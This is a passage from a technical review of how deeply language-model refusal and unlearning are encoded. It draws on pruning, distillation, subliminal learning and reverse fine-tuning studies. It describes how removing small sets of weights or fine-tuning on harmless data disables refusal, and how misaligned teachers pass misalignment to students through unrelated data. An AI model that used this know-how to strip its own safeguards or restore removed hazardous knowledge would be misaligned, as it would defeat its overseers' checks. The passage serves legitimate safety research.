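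The safety-only units made up 1.3% of all units in Llama 2 and 1.4% in Llama 3. Without a system prompt (standing instructions placed before a conversation), removing these units raised the rate of harmful compliance from 18% to 84% in Llama 2 and from 29% to 93% in Llama 3. With a system prompt, the rate rose from 2% to 80% in Llama 3 but only from 3% to 19% in Llama 2, so the instructions could still get Llama 2 to refuse most harmful requests.

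About 71% of Llama 2's units served both safety and general ability, so Li and Kim describe safety as "relying on (not constructed by)" the safety-only units. The model needs the shared units to understand a request and write a coherent refusal, while the safety-only units may do little more than push it toward refusing.

Li and Kim had more success with freezing than Wei and colleagues did. When Li and Kim fine-tuned Llama 2 on ordinary instructions, harmful compliance reached 11.9% without freezing and 3.7% with the safety-only units and a small share of the shared ones frozen. For Llama 3, the figures were 61.2% and 51.4%. Li and Kim froze whole units, whereas Wei and colleagues froze individual weights, and the studies also used different training data and tests. Neither study found that freezing gave full protection.

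Training can also place similar behavior in different parts of a network. Li and Kim trained a base Llama model to follow instructions by changing only the 20% of units that had mattered least. It did at least as well on a conversation test as a model in which every weight could change. If refusal is similar to instruction following, its location could reflect which parts of the network could change during training.

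### Why a few weights can matter so much

The pruning results show that certain weights are necessary, given the rest of the network, but not that they are sufficient. When Orgad and colleagues kept only the weights they had identified and set all the others to zero, the model stopped working. Writing a harmful reply also takes grammar, knowledge and an understanding of the request, which depend on weights that the scoring method is designed to spare.

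*Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024) comes closer to testing sufficiency. Researchers copied the activity of about 20,000 neurons, or 3% to 6% of the total, from models trained with DPO into the same models before DPO. This recovered over 90% of the safety gained from DPO, and random neurons from the same layers served as a control. The result shows that those neurons carry enough information to change the reply, but because the copied activity came from a complete safety-trained network, other parts of that network may have produced the information.

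Abilities that are not superficial can also depend on very few weights. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag, 2026) studied "super weights," single weights whose removal can ruin a model. Setting a few of them to zero raised the perplexity of OLMo-7B from 9.59 to 42,024, so the model lost general language ability that it had acquired over all of pretraining. In five other models, removing the largest weights had no measurable effect, so size alone does not identify the critical weights.

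Removing super weights breaks almost everything the model does, so they are not separable even though there are few of them. Researchers can therefore learn little about how deeply a behavior is encoded from the number of weights that can disable it, unless they also measure what else the model loses. A behavior may involve most of the network and still stop after a small change at one point.

Subramanian and colleagues also tried training only OLMo-1B's largest weights, but its accuracy on a four-choice science test fell from 60.7% to about 25%, the level of guessing. Training the same number of randomly chosen weights in the same kind of layer instead raised accuracy to 64.2%. So a weight can be essential to an existing ability without being a good place to store a new one.

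### A patch or a reorganization

The refusal experiments favor the view that safety training adds a separable mechanism to the model. A small set of weights can control whether a model refuses, and removing them leaves much of its general ability intact. The Olmo results suggest a deeper change, because later training altered how the network produces harmful text, an ability it already had from pretraining.

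Both views can be right because they concern different weights. Orgad and colleagues found almost no overlap between the weights for harmful output and those for refusal. Safety training could add a decision to refuse that is easy to remove, and also reorganize the weights that produce the replies it teaches the model to avoid. But this reorganization does not make the decision to refuse any harder to remove. In Olmo, it reduced harmful output only when researchers then removed the weights in which that output had become concentrated.

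Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) found evidence against separability in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*. They looked for patterns across many weights instead of individual weights. In five Llama and Qwen models, they took the weight change from chat or safety training (ΔW) and found its strongest directions, which account for most of its size. They then fine-tuned the models on math problems or harmful replies and kept only the part of the new weight change that lay along those directions.

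Changes along these directions had a larger effect than changes along random directions in both harmful training and math training. If the directions were specific to safety, they should have mattered more for harmful training. Ponkshe and colleagues then trained models on a mixture of math and harmful examples and removed the part of the change that lay along the same directions. Harmfulness and math accuracy fell together, and the researchers conclude that safety is entangled with general learning.

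This does not rule out a small set of separable weights. The strongest directions in ΔW are those in which training changed the network most, and a few scattered weights might contribute almost nothing to them. Scale may also explain part of the disagreement, since all five models had about 1 to 7 billion weights. In Qwen models of that size, Orgad and colleagues also found that harmful output either could not be separated from general ability or could be removed only by damaging the model.

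## What distillation carries over

A distilled student has its own weights, unlike a rounded or pruned model. It never receives the teacher's fine-tuning change ΔW, so it may not store a behavior the way the teacher did. Whether the behavior survives depends on the training inputs and on the student's starting weights and capacity.

### Matching the teacher's probabilities

At each position in a text, training compares the student's probabilities for the next token, p_S, with the teacher's, p_T. The usual measure of the gap is the KL divergence:

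D_KL(p_T ‖ p_S) = Σ_v p_T(v) · ln( p_T(v) / p_S(v) ),

where the sum covers every token v in the vocabulary. Suppose there are only three tokens and both models are about to answer a harmful request.

| First token | Teacher | Student before training | Student after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sorry" | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| "Sure" | 0.08 | 0.40 | 0.09 |
| "The" | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| KL divergence | 0 | 0.368 | 0.003 |

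This student learned to refuse almost as often as the teacher. But the loss covers only the training texts. If every request in them is harmless, a student can match the teacher perfectly and still comply with harmful requests. Distillation can therefore lose refusal that involves every layer of the teacher and fully preserve refusal that depends on a single weight.

Some methods swap the two models in the formula, so the formula weights each token by the student's probability. The untrained student's loss is then 0.51, mainly because the student gives "Sure" a probability of 0.40 and the teacher gives it only 0.08. This version is common in on-policy distillation, where the student writes the replies and the teacher supplies its probabilities at each step. In off-policy distillation, the student learns from replies that the teacher or someone else wrote.

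Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2026), in *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks*, gave students the teacher's architecture and starting weights, so that a lack of capacity could not explain a failure to copy the teacher. They compared these students with two controls: networks trained without a teacher, and students whose "teacher" gave every answer the same probability. Across image, audio and small language models, the students with a real teacher often agreed with it only slightly more than the controls did. Where they agreed substantially more, they copied the teacher's mistakes more than its correct answers. A student may thus resemble its teacher mostly because both learned from the same data, so measuring the teacher's contribution requires a control student.

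### Same outputs, different depth

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, trained two language models with 100 million weights each. They trained the reference model on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and the other, which they call the oracle, on the English alone. The oracle shows what a model would be like if unlearning had removed its Korean completely. In a second version of the experiment, the reference model learned all four arithmetic operations, while the oracle's data had extra English text in place of multiplication and division.

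The researchers then trained the reference model and a randomly initialized network to match the oracle's probabilities on both the wanted and the unwanted material, until the KL divergence approached zero. With the oracle, this gave them three models that had nearly the same outputs and didn't show the unwanted ability.

A relearning test then measured how fast a suppressed ability returned when each model was fine-tuned on it. The models trained on Korean, or on multiplication and division, for up to 500 steps at several learning rates. The student initialized from the reference model relearned quickly, while the randomly initialized student relearned about as slowly as the oracle. Judged by resistance to retraining, the same behavior was encoded more deeply in the randomly initialized student because the two students had started from different weights.

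Developers rarely have an oracle, so Lee and colleagues repeated the experiment with teachers that had gone through ordinary unlearning. One method raised the teacher's loss on unwanted text, another pushed its predictions on that text toward equal probabilities, and the third, RMU, disrupted its internal representations. All the unlearned teachers relearned quickly. Randomly initialized students distilled from them relearned much more slowly, in some cases almost as slowly as a model that had never seen the unwanted data. The weakest result came from RMU in arithmetic, where the teacher itself solved only 62% of the addition and subtraction problems, compared with 80% for the equal-probability teacher.

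In these experiments, the forgetting was shallow in the teacher, but it survived distillation and was deeper in the student. Survival therefore did not show that the forgetting was deep in the teacher. Rounding weights to 4 bits can undo the forgetting produced by related unlearning methods, so the two kinds of compression can give opposite results for the same sort of training.

The outcome for refusal is less clear. A fresh student that learns from a refusing teacher gets no harmful replies to train on, but it picks up the teacher's general knowledge of chemistry or computers. It could probably still give some harmful help if someone disabled its refusal, though Lee and colleagues did not test this.

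Training a student from scratch is expensive, so they also tried starting from a damaged copy of the unlearned teacher. If θ stands for the teacher's weights, the student starts from

θ' = (1 − α)θ + αβN,

where N is a set of random values like those used to start a new network. The number α sets how much of the teacher to discard, and β sets the strength of the noise. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, a weight of 0.05 paired with a random value of 0.03 becomes 0.4 × 0.05 + 0.06 × 0.03 = 0.0218. With both numbers at 1, nothing of the teacher remains. The researchers then distilled the teacher into this copy, usually until it regained 95% of the teacher's performance on the wanted material.

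A larger α made relearning slower and distillation longer. For Korean, the benefit appeared at α = 0.2 and grew roughly in proportion to the computation, while arithmetic needed an α of about 0.55 for a meaningful gain. At the strongest setting, the student resisted relearning as well as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, and training it took 60% to 80% as much computation. The strength of the noise mattered little, and shrinking the weights without adding noise could also work. A developer can therefore use α to adjust how deep the forgetting is while leaving the model's visible behavior about the same.

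The results were less impressive for Gemma-2-2B, an existing model from which Lee and colleagues tried to remove hazardous knowledge. The model relearned that knowledge more slowly, but its general knowledge score fell by 4.88% on average, and other methods had a similar trade-off. They suspect the cause was too little training, since their distillation text amounted to only 0.015% of the original pretraining data.

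### Losing refusal to harmless data

In practice, students are often chat models that already refuse harmful requests. Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, distilled three such models from larger models in the same families, using a dataset of ordinary instructions. Half of the training loss came from the dataset's answers and half from the teacher's probabilities. As a baseline, they fine-tuned the same students on the same data without a teacher. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that the models complied with, on two sets of requests, when training used the usual chat format.

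| Student and test | Before | Fine-tuned without a teacher | Distilled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, SORRY-Bench | 26.7 | 28.7 | 30.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, HarmBench | 12.2 | 22.5 | 39.8 |
| Gemma-2-2B, SORRY-Bench | 16.0 | 53.2 | 51.4 |
| Gemma-2-2B, HarmBench | 11.6 | 13.3 | 19.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, SORRY-Bench | 36.3 | 41.7 | 41.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, HarmBench | 17.7 | 31.9 | 30.8 |

Distillation weakened refusal in all six rows. In three of them, fine-tuning without a teacher weakened it just as much, so the cause there was probably further training of any kind. Only the Llama results and Gemma's HarmBench result suggest that the teacher had an additional effect.

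The format of the training text also affected the result. Chat models normally receive text with special markers that separate the user's turns from the model's. When the researchers left these markers out during distillation, Gemma's rate on SORRY-Bench rose only to 19.2%. They then varied the format separately for teacher and student, and concluded that the student's format was the main cause. But their figures better fit a combined effect, since Gemma's rate was 51.4% when both models had the markers and between 16.9% and 19.2% when either or both lacked them.

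The students already refused before distillation, so the experiment tested whether their own refusal would last. The teacher had almost no occasion to refuse because the data was harmless. These results therefore don't measure how deeply the teacher had encoded refusal.

Adding harmful requests to the training data does not necessarily make the student model safer. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained three chat models on the replies of OpenAI's o1-mini to about 28,000 harmful prompts in ten languages (*Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*). On a separate test, o1-mini gave unsafe replies to 3.1% of prompts. After training, Gemma-2-2B's rate rose from 5.0% to 21.6% and Qwen3-8B's from 5.7% to 8.3%. The change in Llama-3-8B's rate was not statistically significant.

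The students were trained only on the teacher's finished text, not its probabilities. An automatic judge classed a third of the replies as borderline. One example would be a careful answer to a sensitive historical question. Removing these replies reduced or reversed the damage. A small student may have learned from them to engage with dangerous subjects without learning where the teacher would stop. No control student was trained on unrelated text, so some of the damage may again have come from fine-tuning itself.

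### Passing on safety from pretraining

If a teacher's safety is unusually deep, a student might inherit the depth as well as the behavior. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (Shang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this using SafeLM-1.7B as the teacher. Its developers had rewritten dangerous web pages in its pretraining data as safer text, refusals and educational articles. The student was SmolLM2-1.7B, a similar model with ordinary pretraining. All the models compared received the same later safety training. The researchers measured average harmful compliance before and after fine-tuning each model on grade-school math.

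| Model | Before math (%) | After math (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SafeLM, the safety-pretrained model | 0.16 | 0.80 |
| SmolLM2, ordinary safety training only | 2.58 | 14.16 |
| SmolLM2, on-policy from an ordinary safety-trained teacher | 1.78 | 15.82 |
| SmolLM2, off-policy from SafeLM | 0.31 | 15.47 |
| SmolLM2, on-policy from SafeLM | 0.16 | 5.16 |

The off-policy student complied with almost no harmful requests before the math training, much like SafeLM. Afterward it did slightly worse than a model that SafeLM had never taught. This is the reverse of the Korean experiment, because a behavior that was deep in the teacher became shallow in the student. The on-policy student kept much more of its safety and scored far higher than SafeLM on general ability (48.2% against 27.4%).

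Shang and colleagues attribute the difference to which text the teacher gave feedback on. An off-policy student sees only continuations that a safe teacher would write, whereas an on-policy student sometimes starts to write something harmful and learns from the teacher's probabilities how to turn back. On harmful prompts, the on-policy student gave harmful words much lower probabilities than the off-policy student did. On-policy training resembles Qi and colleagues' remedy for shallow refusal, which was to train on replies that begin harmfully and then recover.

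The transfer was weaker across model families. After the math training, a Llama student with 3 billion weights complied with 11.6% of harmful requests, compared with 18.7% for the same model with ordinary safety training. For a student with 8 billion weights, the figures were 11.9% and 16.7%. The SmolLM2 student's advantage also disappeared when at least a fifth of the later fine-tuning data was harmful, though SafeLM remained much safer under the same conditions. All these results come from a single safety-pretrained teacher.

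The researchers also distilled a teacher pretrained without data on hazardous biology into a student that already knew the subject. During math training, the student's score on a biology test rose only from 31.3% to 32.0%, while the score of a model unlearned with RMU rose from 28.1% to 36.3%. Lee and colleagues had found that a student with prior knowledge relearns quickly, but they fine-tuned on the forgotten material itself, which is a much harder test than unrelated math.

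### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A behavior can also reach a student through data that seems unrelated to it. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) call this subliminal learning in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*. They gave GPT-4.1 nano a system prompt about loving owls and had it generate sequences of numbers. After removing everything except numbers and punctuation, they fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on 10,000 sequences. The copy named the owl as its favorite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. Numbers from a model without the prompt had no such effect.

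Misalignment passed from teacher to student in the same way. The teacher was a copy of GPT-4.1 that had become broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on insecure code. Its student gave misaligned answers about 10% of the time, even after the researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from the training data. Students of aligned teachers gave such answers less than 1% of the time.

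The effect was reliable only when teacher and student started from the same model or closely matched ones. Cloud and colleagues prove a theorem that helps to explain this. Suppose both models start from the same weights, and one small training step changes the teacher's weights by d. On some unrelated input, let g list the sensitivity of the output to each weight. The teacher's output then shifts by g·d, the sum of each sensitivity times the matching change. In the simple case of one output and a squared-error loss, a student that imitates this shift moves its weights along (g·d)g. The overlap between its movement and the teacher's is

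(g·d)g · d = (g·d)² ≥ 0.

With two weights, let the teacher's weight change be d = (0.2, 0.1) and the output's sensitivity to each weight be g = (1, −1). The teacher's output shifts by 0.1, so the student moves along (0.1, −0.1). The student's second weight moves opposite to the teacher's, but the overlap with d is still positive, at 0.02 − 0.01 = 0.01. This overlap is the square of the output shift, so a small step of imitation cannot lead away from what the teacher learned, whatever the input. If the student starts from other weights, its sensitivities differ from the teacher's, so the overlap is no longer a square and can be negative.

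Later experiments confirm the effect, but their results differ on when it occurs. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, found a clear effect in Qwen2.5-7B, a weaker one in Gemma 3 4B and almost none in Ministral 8B. Even Qwen chose some animals less often after training on numbers from a teacher that preferred them.

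Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, saw the effect when they trained a small adapter but not when they updated all the weights. The effect also depended on context. In one setting, Qwen named the wolf 50.4% of the time with the system prompt from its training, but 12.9% of the time with no system prompt, close to its original 8.9%.

*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) reports transfer without an adapter in Pythia-160M, a much smaller model. It also finds that teacher and student need not share starting weights, pretraining data or architecture, though sharing them helps a lot. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% of students showed a stronger preference than any control student, and the median increase among those students was 35.3 percentage points. When the two Pythia models differed in both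 starting weights and data order, the figures were 19% and 0.8 points.

Sharing a model with the teacher no longer helped students consistently when they learned on-policy from the teacher's full probabilities. Those probabilities can favor an animal's name even where the text never mentions it. Transfer fell sharply when Tang and colleagues removed animal names from a version of this training loss, so a large part of the signal was not really hidden.

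Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) propose in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that the student learns the effect of a steering vector, a fixed set of values that changes a model's behavior when added to its internal activations. They found that a system prompt about a favorite animal acts much like a steering vector, and that training on numbers generated under that prompt shifts the student's activations in a similar direction. Undoing the shift along that direction removed more than half of the student's new preference. If an animal's vector could not change the model's preferences when added directly, training on the numbers did not transfer a preference for that animal either.

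This would also explain why transfer between models is weak. A vector that represents "owl" in one model has side effects on which numbers that model chooses, and there is no reason to expect a different model to share them. Blank and colleagues say the account is incomplete because the vector does not reproduce the full effect in Qwen.

Traits can persist over several rounds of distillation. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) reports that when each student teaches the next, a trait fades slowly once it has reached the first student.

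Students can also inherit weakened refusal from a teacher when they are trained on harmless data. In *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) trained students on replies to harmless prompts from teachers with impaired refusal, and a control student on replies from the unimpaired teacher. They divided the students' increase in harmful compliance over the control by the teachers' increase after impairment. The most impaired Qwen2.5 teacher complied with 92% of harmful requests, up from 4%. Its student complied with 60%, compared with 6% for the control, giving a ratio of (60 − 6) / (92 − 4), or 0.61. For the most impaired Llama-2 teacher, the ratio was 0.32. These figures are rough because there were only 100 test prompts. The transfer may also not have been entirely subliminal, since the impaired teachers' harmless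 replies may have differed visibly in tone.

These results make a trait's survival weaker evidence of depth when the student starts from the teacher's own base model. The teacher's preference for owls was shallow, since it came from a prompt and the teacher's weights had not changed, yet it passed to a student through numbers alone. Cloud and colleagues add that distilling a teacher after unlearning may fail to remove the knowledge if the student comes from a similar base. That fits the damaged-copy experiments, in which students that kept more of the teacher's weights relearned faster.

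### Which designs carry information about depth

Apart from chance, a student's starting weights, its inputs and the teacher's outputs on those inputs determine what it learns. Two teachers with identical outputs will therefore produce the same student, however differently they store a behavior. The oracle that never learned Korean and the reference model trained to imitate it have nearly identical outputs. Distilling either one into a fresh network should give almost the same result, even though the reference model still has Korean in its weights.

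Distillation therefore cannot measure separability, stability or the size of ΔW in the teacher. It can detect kinds of depth that are visible in outputs, such as whether refusal extends past the first few tokens or appears in unfamiliar situations, if the training inputs elicit them. On-policy training does this better because the teacher has to predict what comes next after the student's mistakes, in replies that the teacher would never have started.

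The most informative comparison would use two teachers that refuse equally often but learned to refuse in different ways. Each would teach its own copy of the same student, built on an unrelated base model. Both copies would be trained on-policy with the same mixture of harmful and harmless prompts. As a control, a third copy would learn from a teacher without safety training. The researcher would then fine-tune all three students on harmless data and compare how much refusal each one lost. If one teacher's student kept more, that teacher's outputs must have passed on something that the refusal rate didn't measure.

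Shang and colleagues came close to this design. After the math training, compliance with harmful requests rose from 0.16% to 5.16% in one of their two on-policy SmolLM2 students and from 1.78% to 15.82% in the other. The comparison is suggestive, but the two teachers differed in general ability and pretraining data as well as in how they had learned to be safe.

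## Reversing a behavior by further fine-tuning

A researcher can test how deeply fine-tuning changed a model by training it further until its earlier behavior returns and measuring how much training that took. Fine-tuning several students on harmless data and comparing how much refusal each one loses is one form of this test. The researcher can count examples, training steps, or bits, meaning the length of the shortest program that turns the tuned model back. If the earlier behavior returns after little training, the change was shallow by this measure.

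### Why the count needs a comparison

A quick return is ambiguous, because some behaviors are quick to learn from nothing. Suppose an unlearned model needs 50 steps to start answering questions about a subject again. If a model that never learned the subject needs 5,000 steps, the unlearned model must have kept most of the knowledge. If it needs only 60, the unlearned model may have kept almost nothing. The informative quantity is the ratio

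N_never / N_tuned,

where N is the number of steps each model needs. The ratio is 100 in the first case and 1.2 in the second.

*Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026) describes a typical relearning result. Qwen3-8B scored 64.8% on a test of hazardous biology before unlearning and 38.9% afterwards, and 25 steps of retraining brought it back to 61.0%. Much of the knowledge had probably remained, since the retraining used only 100 questions, too few to teach much biology. But some of the gain may have come from learning how to answer questions of that kind. Measuring how much would require retraining a model without the knowledge on the same questions.

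Shang and colleagues had a teacher model that was pretrained without hazardous biology. During fine-tuning on math, its biology score rose only from 24.6% to 25.2%, while the score of the model unlearned with RMU rose far more. Math problems teach no biology, so the unlearned model had probably kept knowledge that it was no longer showing. The two models had different origins, which makes the comparison less exact.

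A suitable comparison is harder to find for refusal, because the earlier behavior is complying with harmful requests, which nearly every base model can already do. Researchers can instead compare two safety-trained models, or measure how quickly a model that has lost refusal and one that never had it learn to refuse.

The step count also depends on the learning rate, so 50 steps in one study are not equivalent to 50 in another. The choice of data matters too. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) found that further training a 32-billion-weight Qwen model on counting words reduced the emergent misalignment caused by two of three datasets. Both had also made the model worse at counting words. The training did not reduce the misalignment caused by the third dataset, bad medical advice, which had made the model better at counting. The same misbehavior could therefore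 look easy or hard to reverse depending on whether the new data happened to repair something the old data had damaged.

### A wrapper around an old ability

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) named this test reverse fine-tuning in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*. They used it alongside pruning and probing on the same small models, whose abilities they knew exactly. Some came from Tracr, a tool that converts a short program directly into network weights, and one of these counted how often the letter "a" occurred in a string. The researchers also trained networks with about 3 million weights on strings from an artificial grammar. These networks learned several tasks, including counting a's, and received varying amounts of training on counting b's.

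Jain and colleagues then fine-tuned the models to count b's. In some of the grammar data, every string contained exactly one more b than a, so the models could take a shortcut by counting the a's as before and adding one.

One grammar-trained network came to rely entirely on the shortcut. Before fine-tuning, it counted a's with 100% accuracy and b's with 27%. Afterwards, it counted b's with 100% accuracy in strings that fit the pattern and 0% in strings that did not, and its accuracy on a's fell to 17.5%. Internally, the network was still counting a's, even though its answers suggested it had lost that ability. It had learned a small adjustment, which Jain and colleagues call a wrapper, on top of the original computation.

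To find the wrapper, they scored neurons by the product of weight and slope, much as Orgad and colleagues later did, and removed those that most hindered counting a's. After fine-tuning at a low learning rate, removing 5 to 15 neurons made the networks better at counting a's and worse at counting b's. In compiled models, removing a single weight could raise accuracy on a's by over 60%. The pruned models still gave a range of answers, so they had not improved by always giving the same one.

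In networks with little prior training on counting b's, whether pruning revived the old ability depended on the learning rate and data used in fine-tuning. Pruning revived it at the lowest learning rate regardless of the data, at the middle rate only if some examples contained the shortcut, and at the highest rate only if every example did. Without a shortcut, the network had to learn to count b's, and higher learning rates let fine-tuning change more of its computation.

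Reverse fine-tuning succeeded more often than pruning. Grammar-trained networks that had been fine-tuned at the highest learning rate learned to count a's again, with or without the shortcut, even where pruning had failed. Further training could therefore still easily restore an ability even if removing a small set of neurons would not.

Networks that had a lot of practice counting b's in pretraining recovered within 100 to 1,000 steps, while those with little practice took about 3,000. The comparison network, which had learned to count b's but never a's, needed about 4,500 steps and a higher learning rate. That is only about 1.5 times as many steps as the slower group, but this was a demanding comparison because that network already knew how to count.

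In the compiled models, reverse fine-tuning failed to restore the original ability when the first round of fine-tuning had used the highest learning rate. Jain and colleagues deliberately used lower learning rates for the reversal than for the original change, which makes the successful reversals more convincing. The failures are less convincing because a higher rate might have brought the ability back.

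Results from simple probes were generally consistent with the reversals. In most cases, the probes could still recover the number of a's from the networks' internal activity. Their performance dropped most clearly in networks that combined a higher learning rate with little practice at counting b's. Networks trained to give wrong answers to the old task also relearned it faster than the comparison networks.

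Jain and colleagues ran the test closest to real language, using 91-million-parameter models that wrote children's stories. They fine-tuned the models in three ways to stop them from writing plot twists, then trained them on stories with twists. The comparison model had never seen a twist in pretraining. The table shows the percentage of stories with a twist at the higher of two learning rates.

| Training against twists | Before reversal | 30 steps | 300 steps | 3,000 steps |
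|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removed stories with twists | 44 | 81 | 81 | 82 |
| Also relabeled another story feature as a twist | 31 | 88 | 50 | 75 |
| Also requested twists but showed stories without them | 12 | 56 | 69 | 75 |
| Comparison, no twists in pretraining | 12 | 31 | 44 | 81 |

The first two models wrote more twists than the comparison model even before the reversal, so part of their lead came from incomplete removal. The third started at the same level as the comparison model and was ahead by step 30. After 3,000 steps the differences had almost disappeared, so measuring only then would have shown no sign of retained ability. Nearly all the percentages are multiples of one-sixteenth, which suggests that each is based on about 16 stories. The models' prediction errors are firmer evidence. The retrained models soon predicted stories with twists better than the comparison model ever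 did.

### Evidence from full-size models

Researchers rarely know exactly what a full-size model learned in pretraining, so they cannot repeat all of this as cleanly. The available results mostly fit the wrapper account. Lee and colleagues found that models quickly relearned what they had been trained to unlearn. Orgad and colleagues removed the weights behind harmful output, then restored much of that output with brief fine-tuning.

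Fine-tuning also suppresses useful abilities by accident. In *Spectral Unforgetting* (2026), performance collapsed on at least one benchmark for 13 of 14 combinations of model and fine-tuning task. Many of these abilities seem to be recoverable. *HyperRepair* (2026) describes a small added network that brought fine-tuned models back to 93.4% of the base models' average general score while keeping 99.5% of the newly trained skill. The system that generates these repairs learned from other fine-tuned models, so it may have supplied some of the recovered ability.

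In *Representational Inertia*, Sharma and Trivedi (2026) found that tuned models also return to earlier behavior when they receive the original model's internal activity partway through the network. The depth at which this happened varied widely between models.

### Elasticity

A fine-tuned behavior might be easy to reverse because the model was pretrained on so much data. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Language Models Resist Alignment* that fine-tuned models tend to spring back toward their pretrained behavior, a property they call elasticity.

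In this argument, compression means predicting data well, not shrinking a model's weights. A model can be used to encode text, and a token it predicts with probability p then takes −log₂ p bits. A token with probability 1/2 takes 1 bit, and one with probability 1/16 takes 4. A model that predicts text better therefore compresses it into fewer bits.

Ji and colleagues consider a model that compresses three datasets together: a large one for pretraining, D₁, a smaller one for alignment, D₂, and a little new data. They prove that, under their assumptions, adding new data changes the compression of the alignment data about |D₁| / |D₂| times as fast as that of the pretraining data. If pretraining used 1,000 times as much data, the model's fit to the alignment data would deteriorate about 1,000 times as fast. They compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same force stretches the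 weaker spring further:

|D₁| · Δ₁ ≈ |D₂| · Δ₂,

where Δ is the change in the KL divergence between the model's predictions and each dataset.

They tested two consequences. The first is resistance, meaning a model moves back toward its earlier behavior more easily than it moves away. They saved copies of three Llama models at three points during fine-tuning, then trained later copies on replies from earlier ones and earlier copies on replies from later ones. Training later copies on earlier replies gave the lower loss in all 27 comparisons, by between 0.0002 and 0.096.

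Ji and colleagues tested the second consequence, rebound, by fine-tuning Llama2-7B and Gemma-2B on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of positive film reviews or safe conversation, then on smaller sets of opposite examples. Models trained on more positive or safe examples started with better scores, but their scores fell faster and ended lower. The decline later slowed, which they attribute to the models nearing their pretrained behavior. Scores initially fell faster in larger Qwen models than in smaller ones, and in TinyLlama copies with more pretraining than in those with less.

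If this is right, more safety training can make refusal better before fine-tuning but worse after it. Safety training that moves the weights further would then make the behavior less resistant to retraining, even though the behavior would count as deeper when measured by how far the weights moved.

However, the theory has a large gap. The theorem assumes that a model learns from all the data together, but real models learn in stages. During later fine-tuning, the training objective does not reward a model for continuing to predict its pretraining data well. The size of an earlier dataset may still matter through its effect on the weights, but the theorem does not describe how. Ji and colleagues say the main theoretical limitation is their assumption about how the data are distributed. They also did not test elasticity over a full course of pretraining and alignment.

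The results have other possible explanations. In the resistance test, the loss depends partly on how predictable the training replies are, and earlier copies may have written more predictable text. All three copies had also gone through some fine-tuning, so the test did not measure a return to the base model. In the rebound test, larger models may learn any new behavior faster. Training unaligned base models on the same opposite examples would help distinguish faster learning from a return to earlier behavior.

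Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, offer a rival account in which rebound depends on the model's current state and on how varied its replies are. In its simplest form, the push on the probability of an aligned reply is proportional to

−p · Σ aᵢ² + (1 − p) · Σ bᵢ²,

where p is that probability, aᵢ is the share of aligned replies that continue with token i, and bᵢ is the same share among other replies. Let p be 0.9, and let the other replies divide evenly among ten tokens. If every aligned reply continues with the same token, the push is −0.9 + 0.01 = −0.89. If the aligned replies also divide evenly among ten tokens, it is only −0.09 + 0.01 = −0.08. Refusals tend to begin with the same few words, so this account predicts a strong push away from them once training begins to favor something else.

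The formula applies equally to aligned and misaligned behavior, so a strongly misaligned model should rebound toward alignment. Pretraining has no special role in the formula. The full theory also includes the direct effect of the new training data and assumes that one example's effect on others stays roughly stable during training.

Huang and colleagues also found that models which had lost their alignment regained it faster than they had first learned it, in tests of safety, emergent misalignment and text sentiment. If models only tended to return to their pretrained behavior, earlier alignment would leave no such trace. A single reversal can therefore mislead, because refusal may be easy to weaken and still leave enough behind to make it easy to restore.

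### Which examples cause the reversal

In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) extended elasticity to individual training examples. They measured the size of each example's gradient, which indicates how strongly training on it would change the model. They then fine-tuned copies of Qwen-2.5-7B on equal numbers of harmless examples. Harmful compliance rose from 2.1% to 18.4% with large-gradient examples, 12.7% with random ones and 5.8% with those near the median.

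Bach and colleagues suggest that examples produce large gradients where safety training moved the model furthest from its pretrained behavior, so training on them undoes that change. The copy trained on large-gradient examples did make predictions closer to the pretrained model's than the median-gradient copy did (KL divergences of 0.14 and 0.18). But the copy trained on random examples was almost as close, at 0.15, even though it complied with far fewer harmful requests. The large gradients also pointed only slightly more toward the pretrained weights, and only in the last layer. They call this evidence preliminary.

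The large-gradient examples were mostly tasks with short answers, whereas the model tended to write at length, so some of the drift may have begun with a change of format. *An Emergent Mirage* shows more clearly how reply length can mislead, because it traced a rapid realignment mostly to that. Before the researchers matched the lengths, 40 examples of safe financial advice sharply reduced misalignment in Qwen2.5-14B, and it stayed low even when they trained the model on risky advice again. Anyone who judged how deeply a behavior was encoded by how quickly it changed would have concluded that the misalignment was extremely shallow and the realignment deep.

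But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, so the figure of 40 examples may mostly reflect how fast the model picked up a new style of answer. Besides a comparison model, a reversal test therefore needs training data that differ from the earlier data only in the behavior under study.

### Safety learned during pretraining

Researchers usually have to infer how deeply a behavior is encoded from the same tests they are trying to validate. Comparing SafeLM with SmolLM2, as Shang and colleagues did, partly avoids this problem because the models' training histories are known and differ mainly in SafeLM's safety pretraining. If training a behavior throughout pretraining encodes it more deeply, a good test of depth should give SafeLM's safety a higher score than SmolLM2's.

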